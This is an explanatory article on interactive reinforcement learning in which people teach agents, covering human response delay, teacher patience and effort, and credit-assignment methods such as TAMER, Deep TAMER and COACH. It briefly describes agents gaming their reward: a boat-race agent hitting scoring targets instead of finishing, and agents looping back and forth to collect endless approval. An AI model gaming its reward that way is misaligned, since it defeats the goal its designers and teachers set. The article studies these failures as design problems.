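# Human delay, limited patience and mental effort in interactive reinforcement learning

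## What does interactive reinforcement learning ask of a human teacher?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number, and a programmer usually writes the rule that produces it. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person, called the teacher, supplies some or all of the learning signal while the agent learns. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, name Cobot, a chat agent from 2000 whose reward came from the users around it, as one of the first such systems. Teachers have since trained agents to play Tetris, drive simulated cars and control physical robots, sometimes using only two keys on a keyboard.

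People can often recognise good behaviour even when nobody can write a formula for it. But they respond slowly compared with a computer, and they eventually stop teaching. If a designer ignores these limits, the agent can learn the wrong thing even when the teacher's judgements are sound.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

A small maze from *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the basic parts of reinforcement learning. The maze is an eight-by-eight grid with some walls, and the agent starts five squares from the goal. The state is the agent's situation, here its coordinates. In each state the agent chooses one of four actions, which are to move north, east, south or west. It receives a reward of −0.01 for every step and +1 for reaching the goal. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means improving that rule.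 A five-step route earns about 0.95 in total and a sixty-step route about 0.40, so the best policy takes the shortest route.

Most agents give later rewards less weight than immediate ones. They try to maximise r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, the agent considers only the next reward.

The programmed reward in the maze is easy to compute and reliable, but it carries little information. A first step towards the goal and a first step away from it both earn −0.01. The agent can't tell which was better until it happens to reach the goal, and then it must work out which of its earlier moves deserve the credit, a problem known as credit assignment. A person who could see the whole maze could judge the first move immediately. Arakawa and colleagues wrote a program to stand in for such a person,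 known as a simulated teacher, which gives +1 when a move brings the agent closer to the goal and −1 when it does not.

Besides speed, the other reason to involve a person is that reward functions are hard to write. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an agent in a boat race that learned to hit special targets along the track instead of heading for the finish, because the targets earned more reward. The maze has an obvious goal, so its reward function needs less care than a household robot's. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) use such a robot as an example of a machine for which nobody has a suitable formula ready.

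### Four ways to teach

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 141 papers and classified the feedback in them along nine dimensions. For this section, it is enough to divide feedback into four broad kinds.

The simplest form of teaching is evaluative feedback, in which the teacher signals approval or disapproval of what the agent has just done. The teacher must be able to recognise a good move but need not be able to make one. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had nine people train agents to play Tetris and nineteen train agents on Mountain Car, a task in which a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills to build enough momentum to climb out. At least a quarter of the teachers in each group could not program. The four Mountain Car teachers without a computer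 science background did as well as, or marginally better than, the other fifteen.

With action advice, the teacher tells the agent which action to take. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) calls such advice "contextual instructions", and people can give it by speech or gesture. In the maze, disapproval of a step north leaves the agent three other directions to choose from, whereas "go east" specifies one. But the teacher has to know the right action. Knox and Stone point out that a teacher will sometimes see that the agent has done badly without being able to tell why, which makes advice much harder to give than simple disapproval.

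In a comparison, the agent shows two stretches of behaviour and the teacher picks the better one. The method in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) fits a reward function to such choices, and the agent then learns from that function as if a programmer had written it. Judging whole routes through the maze is easier than judging two single moves, since the teacher can see how each route turned out. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) makes the same point about comparisons in general. But a comparison gives no information about options that the agent did not show. In *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, Cui, Koppol and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that asks its teacher to rank two equally bad ways of gripping an object. The teacher may struggle to choose,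 and cannot indicate a good grip.

Finally, the teacher can take the controls. In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task from the start. In an intervention, the teacher watches the agent, takes over to prevent or correct an error, and hands control back once it is safe. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) study interventions with simulated cars on motorways and roundabouts. Strictly speaking, much of this work is imitation learning, where the agent copies the teacher's actions and need not maximise any reward, but a person who supervises such an agent faces the same difficulties. Taking the controls also demands the most skill. For example, many people could tell a good helicopter flight from a bad one, but few can fly a helicopter, even in simulation.

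The demands on the teacher also depend on who starts the exchange. Metz and colleagues distinguish feedback that the teacher volunteers from feedback that the agent requests, and such a request is called a query. A teacher who volunteers feedback has to keep watching and decide when to give it, and their silence is ambiguous. Knox and Stone's agent learned nothing from a step that received no feedback, because the teacher might have been looking elsewhere or might have left, satisfied with the result.

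### How a person differs from a reward function

Earlier experiments on human feedback sometimes assumed that people give rewards as a programmed function does. Arakawa and colleagues list the assumptions: precise numerical rewards, no delay, a reward at every time step, and rewards that continue forever. They replaced all four with a simulated teacher that could only approve or disapprove, gave no signal at some steps, and stopped at a set time. Its signals arrived in the same step with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6, and two steps late with probability 0.1. Delay alone could make an agent perform worse than it would have without a teacher, if the agent treated late signals as immediate.

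Human approval also differs from ordinary reward in content, because it already takes account of where a move is likely to lead. An agent that treats it as ordinary reward can go badly wrong. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) observed that people lean towards positive reward and showed that this can lead to what they call the "positive circuits" problem. Suppose a teacher in the maze gives +1 for a step towards the goal and only −0.5 for a step away. An agent that adds up all future approval, with γ close to 1, does best by stepping back and forth without end, because it gains 0.5 per round trip, while reaching the goal would end the episode and stop the approval.

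A low discount factor (γ) avoids the trap because the agent then takes whichever move it predicts the teacher will like best. Designers had been choosing low values for years without remarking on the pattern. With programmed rewards, γ is rarely below 0.9, but projects that used human reward had gone as low as 0.7, and TAMER, Knox and Stone's own method of learning to predict a teacher's feedback, sets it to 0. But if each signal is feedback on one recent move, the agent has to identify which move, so the timing of the signal matters a great deal.

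### Delay, patience and effort

People therefore do worse than a reward function in three ways. Delay is the time between a behaviour and the arrival of the teacher's judgement of it. Patience is how long the teacher keeps giving signals. Effort is the attention and thought each signal requires.

Metz and colleagues group latency, fatigue and cognitive load under a single quality, "ease". This is reasonable from the teacher's side, since all three make teaching harder, but it is too coarse for designing an agent because the remedies have little in common. If a teacher responds half a second late, the agent can apply the feedback to what it was doing half a second earlier. If the teacher leaves after ten minutes, the agent needs some way to carry on alone. If the teacher finds the questions difficult, the agent needs to ask easier questions, or fewer of them.

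Teachers can also lose patience without being tired. Most of Knox and Stone's Tetris teachers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game. They said they stopped because they did not think they could train the agent to play any better.

The limits affect one another, however. Asking the teacher to compare two recorded clips almost removes delay as a problem for learning, because the question identifies the behaviour and an answer that comes a minute later is as good as an immediate one. Kaufmann and colleagues regard this freedom as the key to making human feedback practical, since the agent does not have to wait and the person does not have to be there all the time. But it takes more effort, because the teacher has to watch two clips to make one choice. When the teacher instead supervises the agent and intervenes, inattention can cause delay. Zhu and colleagues argue that supervisors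 take over late when they are distracted, when small errors build up too slowly to notice, or when they have come to trust an improving agent. In their own data collection, the person sometimes took control too late to prevent a crash.

The clearest conflict is between delay and patience. The car in Knox and Stone's Mountain Car experiment acted about every 150 milliseconds. At that rate, the car takes 4,000 steps in ten minutes. A teacher who presses a key every two seconds gives 300 signals in that time and so can label at most 7.5 per cent of the steps. About thirteen steps pass between presses, and a press that comes half a second after the move it refers to arrives three steps late.

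Slowing the agent down helps with both problems but makes the session proportionally longer. In the table, only the speed varies, while the number of steps stays at 4,000 and the teacher still presses a key every two seconds.

| Time per step | Length of session | Signals given | Largest share of steps labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 milliseconds | 10 minutes | 300 | 7.5% |
| 500 milliseconds | 33 minutes | 1,000 | 25% |
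| 1 second | 67 minutes | 2,000 | 50% |
| 2 seconds | 2 hours 13 minutes | 4,000 | 100% |

Few volunteers will press a key 4,000 times over more than two hours. The teacher's standards may also shift during a long session. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) gives the example of a search task in which a teacher may at first reward an agent for exploring and later penalise the same behaviour because they now expect it to head for the target. Some agents also cannot slow down. A real helicopter has to keep flying, and even in simulation a slower clock may change the nature of the task.

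The calculation overstates the work of teaching in one respect, because it counts each signal as a label for only one step. An agent that learns a general pattern from 300 labels can apply it to steps that nobody judged. People can also give signals faster than by pressing keys. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people to hover a mouse pointer over a scale while they watched an agent, which yields a value at every step. The study's data contain two values per second, so ten minutes produces about 1,200, four times as many as the key presses in the example. With ten minutes of such feedback, the agents' success rate rose by up to 30 per cent over ordinary reinforcement learning. But the teacher has to watch the whole time. Zhang and colleagues describe human guidance as potentially time-consuming and cognitively demanding, and they trained a second network to imitate the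 teacher so that the person could leave. Ji and Chen, who reused the recordings, consider continuous supervision unsustainable. They also describe the data as the largest human study of real-time guidance up to then, and no task in it took more than ten minutes of anyone's feedback.

Larger learning problems require far more time than sessions of that length. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* deals with systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, for which direct human reward would be "prohibitively expensive". A hundred hours at 150 milliseconds a step comes to 2.4 million steps, and a key press every two seconds for that long comes to 180,000 presses. With comparisons, the teacher gives feedback far less often, on as little as 1 per cent of the agent's actions according to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. That can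 still be a lot of work. Zhu and colleagues say that Atari video games require more than 5,500 labels for each policy. They add that most robotics researchers who work with preferences use a simulated teacher to save money. Much of the evidence on comparisons in robotics therefore doesn't reflect human delay or boredom.

The calculation assumes a key press every two seconds, but the true rate depends on the person and the task. Drawing on experience and studies of human response times, Knox and Stone suggested as a rule of thumb that a person can label individual actions when steps are several seconds apart, but not when there are several steps per second. They had not studied where the threshold lies between those rates.

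## How quickly can people respond, and should the agent slow down or wait?

Knox and Stone's rule of thumb rests partly on laboratory psychology. In their 2009 paper they reproduced a figure by the psychologist William Hockley, who in 1984 analysed how long people take over two simple tasks. In visual search, a person looks for a target among several items on a screen. In memory search, the person memorises a few items and then decides whether a new one was among them. More items make both tasks harder. Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues report in *A Need for Speed* (2016) that Hockley's mean response times ranged from 540 to 1,094 milliseconds.

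Most of the responses behind those averages cluster together, but a minority come much later. Hockley described each response time as the sum of two random times. One follows a bell curve with mean μ, and the other an exponential curve with mean τ, which produces the long tail of slow responses. The overall mean is μ + τ. In visual search, extra items mainly raised μ, so even the fastest responses came later. In memory search, they mainly raised τ, so the fastest responses hardly changed while the slow ones became slower.

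The difference matters to an agent that has to estimate how late a signal is. Suppose μ is 500 milliseconds, τ is 100, and a harder judgement adds 200 milliseconds to the mean. Ignoring the width of the bell curve, one response in twenty then takes longer than about 1,000 milliseconds if the increase is all in μ, or about 1,400 if it is all in τ. The agent can allow for an increase in μ by assuming a longer delay, but a larger τ also makes the delays more scattered, so no single estimate will fit them.

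Palmer, Horowitz and colleagues (2011), in *What Are the Shapes of Response Time Distributions in Visual Search?*, collected about 4,000 trials from each of 28 people. Some looked for a red upright bar among green ones, which typically takes no longer when there are more bars. Others looked for the same bar among green upright and red horizontal ones, which typically takes about 10 milliseconds longer for each added item. The hardest task, finding a digital 2 among digital 5s, typically takes 30 to 60 milliseconds longer per added item. Going from 3 items to 18 therefore adds 450 to 900 milliseconds to the hardest search, and its response times also varied more as items were added. The participants were experienced, took frequent breaks and knew exactly what they were looking for, and few people teaching an agent have all these advantages.

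### Why judging takes longer than reacting

A person reacting to a light only has to notice it and press a key chosen in advance. A teacher has to find the relevant part of the screen, see what the agent did, compare that with what it should have done, and decide whether to approve or disapprove. Sometimes the teacher must also wait to see the consequences. In Mountain Car, for instance, driving away from the goal may be a mistake, or it may be a way to build the momentum needed to climb the hill.

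In *Atari-HEAD*, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) tracked people's eyes as they played Atari video games. In two examples from the game Frostbite, the player took 217 milliseconds to choose an action in a simple situation, looking at one spot, and 1,158 milliseconds in a complicated one, making a series of eye movements. The players were choosing their own actions, but judging an agent's action requires much the same inspection. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also report that less avid users need longer to decide on their feedback.

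Designers of teachable agents have often assumed a delay rather than measured it. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every signal came between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after the behaviour it referred to. This looks optimistic, because most of Hockley's range of mean response times is above 0.6 seconds, although a teacher watching a single car can often anticipate its next move.

### Two speeds in the TAMER experiments

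Knox and Stone ran their two tasks at very different speeds. In Tetris the agent acted less than once a second, and teachers could easily judge individual actions. The program applied each signal to the latest action. The pace was slow partly because an action was the whole placement of a falling piece, not each nudge to the left or right. A designer can sometimes give the teacher more time by having the agent make fewer, larger decisions.

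In Mountain Car, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so a response that took between 540 and 1,094 milliseconds arrived roughly four to seven steps late. The program therefore had to spread the credit for each signal over several recent steps.

Teaching worked at both speeds, but the gains were larger in Tetris. By their third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while most of the earlier programs that Knox and Stone listed had learned almost nothing by then. In Mountain Car, the taught agents beat a standard learning algorithm for the first five attempts, and after that the two were comparable. That algorithm had been tuned to do well after twenty attempts. Agents with the five worst teachers did somewhat worse than it did. But the tasks differ in more than speed. Tetris is notoriously hard for the type of algorithm that Knox and Stone used as a comparison,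 while Mountain Car is easy for it, so we can't tell from these experiments how much of the gap is due to speed.

### Slowing the agent down

Peng and colleagues tested the effect of speed more directly in a preliminary study, in which 60 people trained agents that took a step every 0.5, 0.75, 1 or 2 seconds. The slower agents needed more time but fewer actions to learn the task, and they received more explicit feedback. Slower training might well be better for a robot that could wear out or break things, because it would take fewer actions while learning.

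A slow agent also wastes time on steps where it already knows what to do. Peng and colleagues therefore built one that slowed down only when it was unsure. It took the form of a virtual dog in a house with coloured rooms. The teacher rewarded or punished the dog while it tried to carry out a preset command, such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". The dog assigned a probability to each task the command might mean, updated the probabilities with the feedback, and acted on the likeliest task. It measured its uncertainty about the next move by the entropy

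H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

where p(a) is the probability that action a is the best one. H is 0 when the dog is certain and 1.39 when four moves are equally likely. The time per step, in seconds, was

T = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−10(H − 0.5))).

The dog took a step about every 0.5 seconds when it was certain of its next move, every 1.8 seconds when two moves were equally likely, and every 2 seconds when four were. It could be certain of its move while still unsure of its task. For example, it would move quickly down a long corridor if every task it was considering lay beyond the same door.

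For the main experiment, Peng and colleagues recruited another 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person trained two dogs on the same three commands. One dog moved at a constant speed, either fast (0.5 seconds a step) or slow (2 seconds), and the other adapted its speed. The adaptive dog learned in significantly less time than the slow dog, with a similar number of actions. It needed significantly fewer actions than the fast dog and about the same time. There was no significant difference in how likely the three were to learn the task. The adaptive dog roughly matched the better of the other two on each measure, which is a weaker result than Peng and colleagues' claim that it "dominates" them.

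Teachers also gave the adaptive dog more feedback when it was moving slowly. One teacher found it less stressful to have time to decide between reward and punishment. Speed may not fully explain the difference, because the dog slowed down exactly when it was confused, and confused behaviour may attract more feedback at any speed. The preliminary study did not have this problem, and its results also suggest that people give more feedback when the dog moves slowly. Teachers who were told why the dog changed speed gave significantly more feedback than those left to guess, though their dogs learned no better.

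Most teachers nevertheless disliked the changes of speed. Of the 87 per cent who had a preference, 73 per cent chose the constant-speed dog, because they found it easier to predict or control.

The teacher can also decide when to slow the game. In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Yu, Yang and colleagues, ten volunteers trained agents to play Pac-Man on a five-by-five board and to balance a pole on a cart. Pressing a key slowed the game to a speed at which a person could respond. The program could also repeat the teacher's last signal over successive steps, since a pole that is falling to the right needs the same push for many frames. Although the researchers set the teachers' share of steps at about 1 per cent, one training run took 1 to 1.5 hours, and each volunteer completed five. Yu and colleagues ruled out a medium-sized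 Pac-Man board as impractical because a run would have taken about 17 hours, roughly 11 times as long. Most of that time goes on the 30,000 games the agent needs. Slowing the game on demand makes each signal easier to give, but the teacher still has to sit through the training.

### Pausing and rewinding

Instead of slowing down, the agent can pause at every step to give the user time to respond, as in a system that Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe. Each signal then clearly refers to the step on the screen, but the session lasts as long as all the user's response times combined.

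In *Let's Do the Time Warp Again*, Burn, Crabbe and Hwa (2021) let the teacher decide when to pause. Their agent learned Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The teacher pressed a key to freeze training, stepped back through up to 50 earlier states, picked the one where advice would have helped, and took control of the frog from there. The program restored both the game and the agent's learned weights to that moment.

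The 49 teachers, all college students, taught for at most ten minutes each. After training further on their own, their agents reached an average reward of 41 per game, compared with 26 for agents that had no teacher. Agents taught by already trained programs, which stayed throughout training, reached 42 to 45. No group of people taught without the rewind, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from it. Rewinding also did not completely remove the problem of speed, because the game continued in real time once the teacher took control, and every moment of hesitation counted as advice to stand still.

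### Recording play frame by frame

Delay also introduces errors into demonstrations. Atari games normally run at 60 frames a second, and Zhang, Walshe and colleagues put human reaction time in such games at 250 to 300 milliseconds. In an example from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the player sees that the paddle must go left but moves it 287 milliseconds (17 frames) later, when the ball is already lost. An agent that learns from the recording will pair "left" with the wrong frame.

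For the Atari-HEAD dataset, the game therefore stopped at every frame until the player pressed a key. Players could also hold a key down to run the game at 20 frames a second. Four amateurs played 20 games for a total of 117 hours, in 15-minute sessions separated by rests of at least 15 minutes, and produced nearly 8 million actions. Their average score in Breakout was 440, compared with about 31 in two earlier studies at full speed. Researchers still train models on the recordings, as in *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making* (2026), where the models predict the player's action from the frames on screen.

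Picture and action probably still fall out of step when players hold a key down, although Zhang, Walshe and colleagues write that this procedure guarantees a match at every step. They report eight million actions in 117 hours, or about 19 a second. That is close to the maximum of 20, so the players must have held a key down most of the time. At that speed, a player who reacts in 250 to 300 milliseconds will release the key five or six frames late unless they saw the change coming. This is still a mismatch, though much smaller than 17 frames.

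Slowing the game also changes the task, because a person who can stop to think in front of every obstacle no longer needs quick reflexes. Zhang, Walshe and colleagues ask that nobody submit the scores to gaming competitions. The change does little harm if the aim is to record good decisions. It matters more if the agent is to learn how people cope with time pressure, or if the teacher will later have to supervise the agent at full speed.

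### How teachers feel about a slow agent

Teachers also notice when an agent does not respond to their advice right away. In *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues (2021) asked people with no background in machine learning to guide an agent through a maze in Minecraft using the arrow keys. Each person taught four versions of the agent. One followed each instruction immediately for a single step, one did the same after a two-second pause, one followed each instruction for five steps, and one obeyed only 60 per cent of the time.

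In an earlier study by Krening and Feigh, teachers could see the whole maze and consistently gave the delayed agent the worst ratings. When Srivastava and colleagues hid part of the maze, 24 teachers rated the delayed agent about as well as the immediate one in a version without hazards. In a version with water that ended the attempt, 30 teachers found the delayed agent the least frustrating of the four agents and as intelligent as the immediate one, but it took much longer to train.

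Srivastava and colleagues recommend a short delay when the teacher cannot see everything, so that the teacher has time to decide on the next instruction. This is plausible, but they tried only one length of delay, and the comparison with the fully visible maze is across separate experiments with different people. Many teachers still cared about speed. In the maze with water, 47 per cent mentioned the agent's promptness when explaining what had frustrated them. The unreliable agent annoyed people most in both mazes, so a designer who adds a pause should at least make sure the agent then does what the teacher asked.

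### When the agent cannot wait

All of these remedies need a task that can be paused. A simulator can freeze or go back, and some robots can wait between actions. The system that pauses at every step, for example, ran on Nao, a small humanoid robot. Other physical tasks can't be paused so easily. A real car on a hill, for instance, would roll backwards while its teacher was thinking. For tasks that move too fast for a person to label each action, Knox and Stone instead gave their agent a way to estimate which of its recent actions a late signal referred to.

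## How does an agent work out which action late feedback refers to?

Knox and Stone based TAMER on the view that credit assignment is much easier with human feedback than with a programmed reward. An attentive teacher can judge an action soon after seeing it, so the agent has to consider only its actions from the last second or so. It cannot be sure which of these the teacher meant, so it divides the credit for each feedback signal among them according to how likely each one is.

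### Sharing out the credit

The designer starts by choosing a probability density f over the teacher's delay. The area under f between two delays is the probability that the true delay lies between them. If a step began b seconds before the signal and ended a seconds before it, its credit is

c = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = a to x = b.

The credits of all the steps add up to 1. Knox and Stone always used densities that are zero below 0.2 seconds because they assumed nobody can respond faster than that.

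For Mountain Car they chose Uniform(0.2, 0.6), which treats every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. The density is 1 / (0.6 − 0.2) = 2.5 in that range and zero elsewhere. They also gave an example with a long tail, Gamma(2.0, 0.28). With a shape of 2.0 and a scale of 0.28 seconds, its formula is

f(x) = x e^(−x/0.28) / 0.28².

This curve starts at zero, peaks at 0.28 seconds and has a mean of 0.56 seconds. To meet the 0.2-second minimum, a designer has to shift the curve right or cut off its left end.

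Suppose the car takes a step every 150 milliseconds and the teacher presses the approval key just as a step ends. The table shows how much credit each earlier step gets under the uniform density and under the gamma density when it starts at 0.2 seconds.

| Step, counting back from the key press | Seconds before the key press | Credit, Uniform(0.2, 0.6) | Credit, gamma starting at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
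| 1 | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.375 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.75 to 0.90 | 0 | 0.13 |
| All older steps | more than 0.90 | 0 | 0.29 |

Under the uniform density, step 2 gets less credit than steps 3 and 4 because only 0.1 seconds of it falls inside the range, which gives it 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25. The gamma density allows for slow responses, like those in Hockley's data, but gives each step less than a fifth of the credit.

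### One update, worked through

TAMER learns to predict the teacher's signal. It describes each state and action with a list of numbers φ, called features, and multiplies each feature by a weight w. The sum of the products is the predicted signal. When a real signal h arrives, the agent blends the features of its recent steps in proportion to their credit, compares the prediction for the blend with h, and adjusts the weights:

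φ̄ = Σ cₜφₜ
error = h − w·φ̄
w ← w + α × error × φ̄

Here α is the step size, which sets how far the weights move at each update.

The real Mountain Car agent had many features for position and speed, but suppose it has only two, "push left" and "push right", each 1 when the car pushes that way and 0 otherwise. The car pushed right in the two most recent steps and left in the two before them. With the uniform credits, the blend is 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75 for left and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 for right. Both weights start at 0, so the agent predicts 0. The teacher gives +1, so the error is 1. If α is 0.2, the weight for left rises to 0.2 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.15 and the weight for right rises to 0.2 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.05.

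TAMER always takes the action with the highest predicted signal, so the car now pushes left. If TAMER had given all the credit to the latest step, the weight for right would be 0.2 and the weight for left would still be 0, so the car would push right, the opposite of what the teacher meant.

The push to the right still received a credit of 0.05, which may have been misplaced. Misplaced credit does little harm if the action that follows the good one varies, because the credit is spread across different actions, but it does more harm if the same action always follows and gets a share of every reward.

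Only the Mountain Car agent used credit sharing, because the Tetris agent acted slowly enough to do without it. The Tetris agent started fast, but one of the earlier programs eventually scored higher, clearing 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. In Mountain Car, the taught agents collected more total reward over twenty attempts than either of two versions of a standard learning algorithm. Knox and Stone did not train a Mountain Car agent without credit sharing, so the experiment does not show how much the method contributed.

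### Deep TAMER

TAMER's weighted sum relies on a designer to supply good features, and it works badly when the state is an image. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the sum with a neural network that learned to play the Atari game Bowling from the screen. Before any teaching, they trained part of the network to compress two screen images, 51,200 numbers in all, into 100 numbers. The teacher's feedback then only had to train the much smaller part that turns those 100 numbers into a predicted feedback signal.

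Deep TAMER calculates credit with the same integral but uses it differently. For each step in the window, the network tries to reduce the loss

ℓ = c × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²,

where Ĥ(s, a) is the signal it predicts for action a in state s. TAMER blends the steps and compares the blend with the signal. Deep TAMER compares every step with the whole signal separately, and a step with more credit has more influence.

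If the two-feature example repeats many times, TAMER's weights settle at 1.2 for left and 0.4 for right, since 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 1, and the car still prefers left. Deep TAMER's loss, however, is lowest when both predictions equal 1, so the preference disappears. Credit weights slow the learning of a wrong association but do not prevent it. The agent needs other signals to separate the two actions, such as disapproval when it pushes right at the wrong moment.

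Warnell and colleagues also reused each signal. The agent stored every signal in a replay buffer, along with all the steps given some credit for it. It updated the network whenever a new signal arrived, and also on a random sample from the buffer every ten steps. Teachers gave a signal about once every 25 steps, so in 100 steps the agent made about four updates from new feedback and ten from stored feedback. This is useful when the teacher has little patience, because the agent can learn several times from one key press. But the buffer never discarded anything, so signals from early in a session would continue to influence the agent even if the teacher's standards had changed.

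Warnell and colleagues used a very wide delay window, uniform from 0.2 to 4 seconds. The game ran at about 20 steps a second, so each signal applied to about 76 steps, and each step received roughly 1.3 per cent of the credit. With one signal every 1.25 seconds, a typical step fell within the windows of three signals. The agent was therefore learning more about which stretches of play the teacher liked than about which individual actions. This suits Bowling, where the player's only decisions for each ball are where to stand, when to release it, and whether and when to make it spin.

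Nine people each taught an agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents passed their teachers' own scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score by the end. The original TAMER, with five teachers, learned nothing useful from the same images. Warnell and colleagues attribute this to its linear model, which is plausible. But they did not vary the delay window on its own, so the good scores are not evidence that 0.2 to 4 seconds was the right choice.

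### COACH

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) presented COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm that uses each of the teacher's signals to make recent actions more or less likely, rather than predicting the signals. They designed it this way because they had found, in an experiment with a virtual dog, that people judge an action against what the agent usually does.

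COACH's policy gives each action a probability π(s, a), which depends on a set of adjustable numbers θ. At every step the agent carries out two updates:

e ← λe + ∇π(s₋d, a₋d) / π(s₋d, a₋d)
θ ← θ + α f e

Here s₋d and a₋d are the state and action from d steps ago, and ∇π is the change in θ that most increases the probability of that action. Dividing by π corrects for the agent taking likely actions more often. The eligibility trace e is a fading record of these changes, and λ sets how slowly it fades. The teacher's feedback f then moves θ along the trace if positive and against it if negative.

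COACH handles delay by skipping the last d steps, which the teacher has had no time to judge, and spreading the credit backwards from there. MacGlashan and colleagues tested it on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They set d to 6 steps, or 0.198 seconds, and λ to 0.95 for ordinary feedback.

They also put typical human delays at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so d covers only the fastest responses. At 30 decisions a second, if the teacher responds half a second after an action, that action is 15 steps old and nine newer steps are already in the trace. The action has 0.95⁹, or 63 per cent, of the newest step's weight, so all nine newer steps get more credit than the right one. Most of those steps probably repeated the same action, so the error matters mainly when the robot has just changed what it is doing.

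The teacher could also choose how far back a signal reached. The +1 and −1 buttons used the trace that fades by half in about 0.45 seconds. The +4 button used a second trace with λ = 0.9999, which takes almost four minutes to fade by half. Each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, so a +4 rewarded nearly everything the robot had done so far. In one task, the teacher taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then pressed +4. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

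COACH learned all five behaviours that MacGlashan and colleagues tried. TAMER, which assumed delays uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, learned the three simple behaviours but not the two that combined several parts. The only teacher was a co-author of the paper, and the results are qualitative. TAMER failed mainly because it treats feedback as a value to predict, not because of delay. A small reward can therefore weaken an action that earlier earned a large one. In one test, the robot had learned from many rapid rewards to stay still near the ball. A single further reward for staying lowered its prediction for that action, and it drove off.

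### What the convergence analysis proves

COACH's name promises convergence, meaning that with enough feedback the policy settles on one that it can't improve by small changes. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, examined whether it does this for three kinds of feedback. With reward feedback, the teacher scores only the immediate result of an action. With policy feedback, the teacher gives 1 for the right action and 0 for any other. With advantage feedback, the signal is

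A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the total future reward that the agent can expect from state s if it behaves as usual, and Q(s, a) is what it can expect if it takes action a first. The advantage is positive when an action is better than the agent's usual behaviour.

Shah and colleagues proposed a variant called E-COACH. It clears the trace at the start of each episode, does not let it fade within the episode, and multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor:

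e ← e + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)
θ ← θ + α γᵗ f e

E-COACH provably converges for all three kinds of feedback, though it may stop at a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

The original COACH leaves out γᵗ and so behaves as if future rewards counted in full. Shah and colleagues show the problem in an example with five states in a row. The agent starts in the middle. Going left gives a reward of 4 and then 10, and going right gives 10 at once. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, which is more than 10 only if γ is above 0.6. COACH learns to go left even when γ is 0.3 and going left is worth only 7.

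They write that COACH also ends up with a poor policy under policy feedback, for the same reason. This claim is harder to accept, because if approval can continue forever, the teacher's preferred policy receives a 1 at every step, and no other policy can do better at any discount factor.

The proof for E-COACH also relies on approval never stopping, which is a problem for tasks that end at a goal. An agent one step from the goal earns 1 by finishing, but it earns γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … by stepping away and back forever, which is more than 1 once γ exceeds about 0.62. This "positive circuits" problem did not appear in Shah and colleagues' simulation, a ten-by-ten grid on which E-COACH did well with all three kinds of feedback.

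In all of the proofs, the signal arrives straight after the action, so none of them covers late feedback. But the same algebra suggests that delay harms this type of algorithm less than one might expect. Suppose a signal about one action arrives late and also rewards later actions. The agent chose those later actions at random from its policy, without regard to the signal. Because COACH divides by π, their contributions cancel out on average, leaving the correct update plus noise.

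This argument holds only if the policy hardly changes between the action and the signal, and if the signal arrives before the agent clears the trace. The noise is also a problem. A program can average it out over millions of signals, but the teachers in the Bowling experiment gave about a thousand.

### What real-time systems assume about delay

Designers continue to choose the delay in advance, and their choices differ widely.

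| Study | Task | Assumed delay |
|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone (2009) | Mountain Car | anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds |
| MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) | TurtleBot, with COACH | 0.198 seconds, then a fading trace |
| MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) | TurtleBot, with TAMER | anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds |
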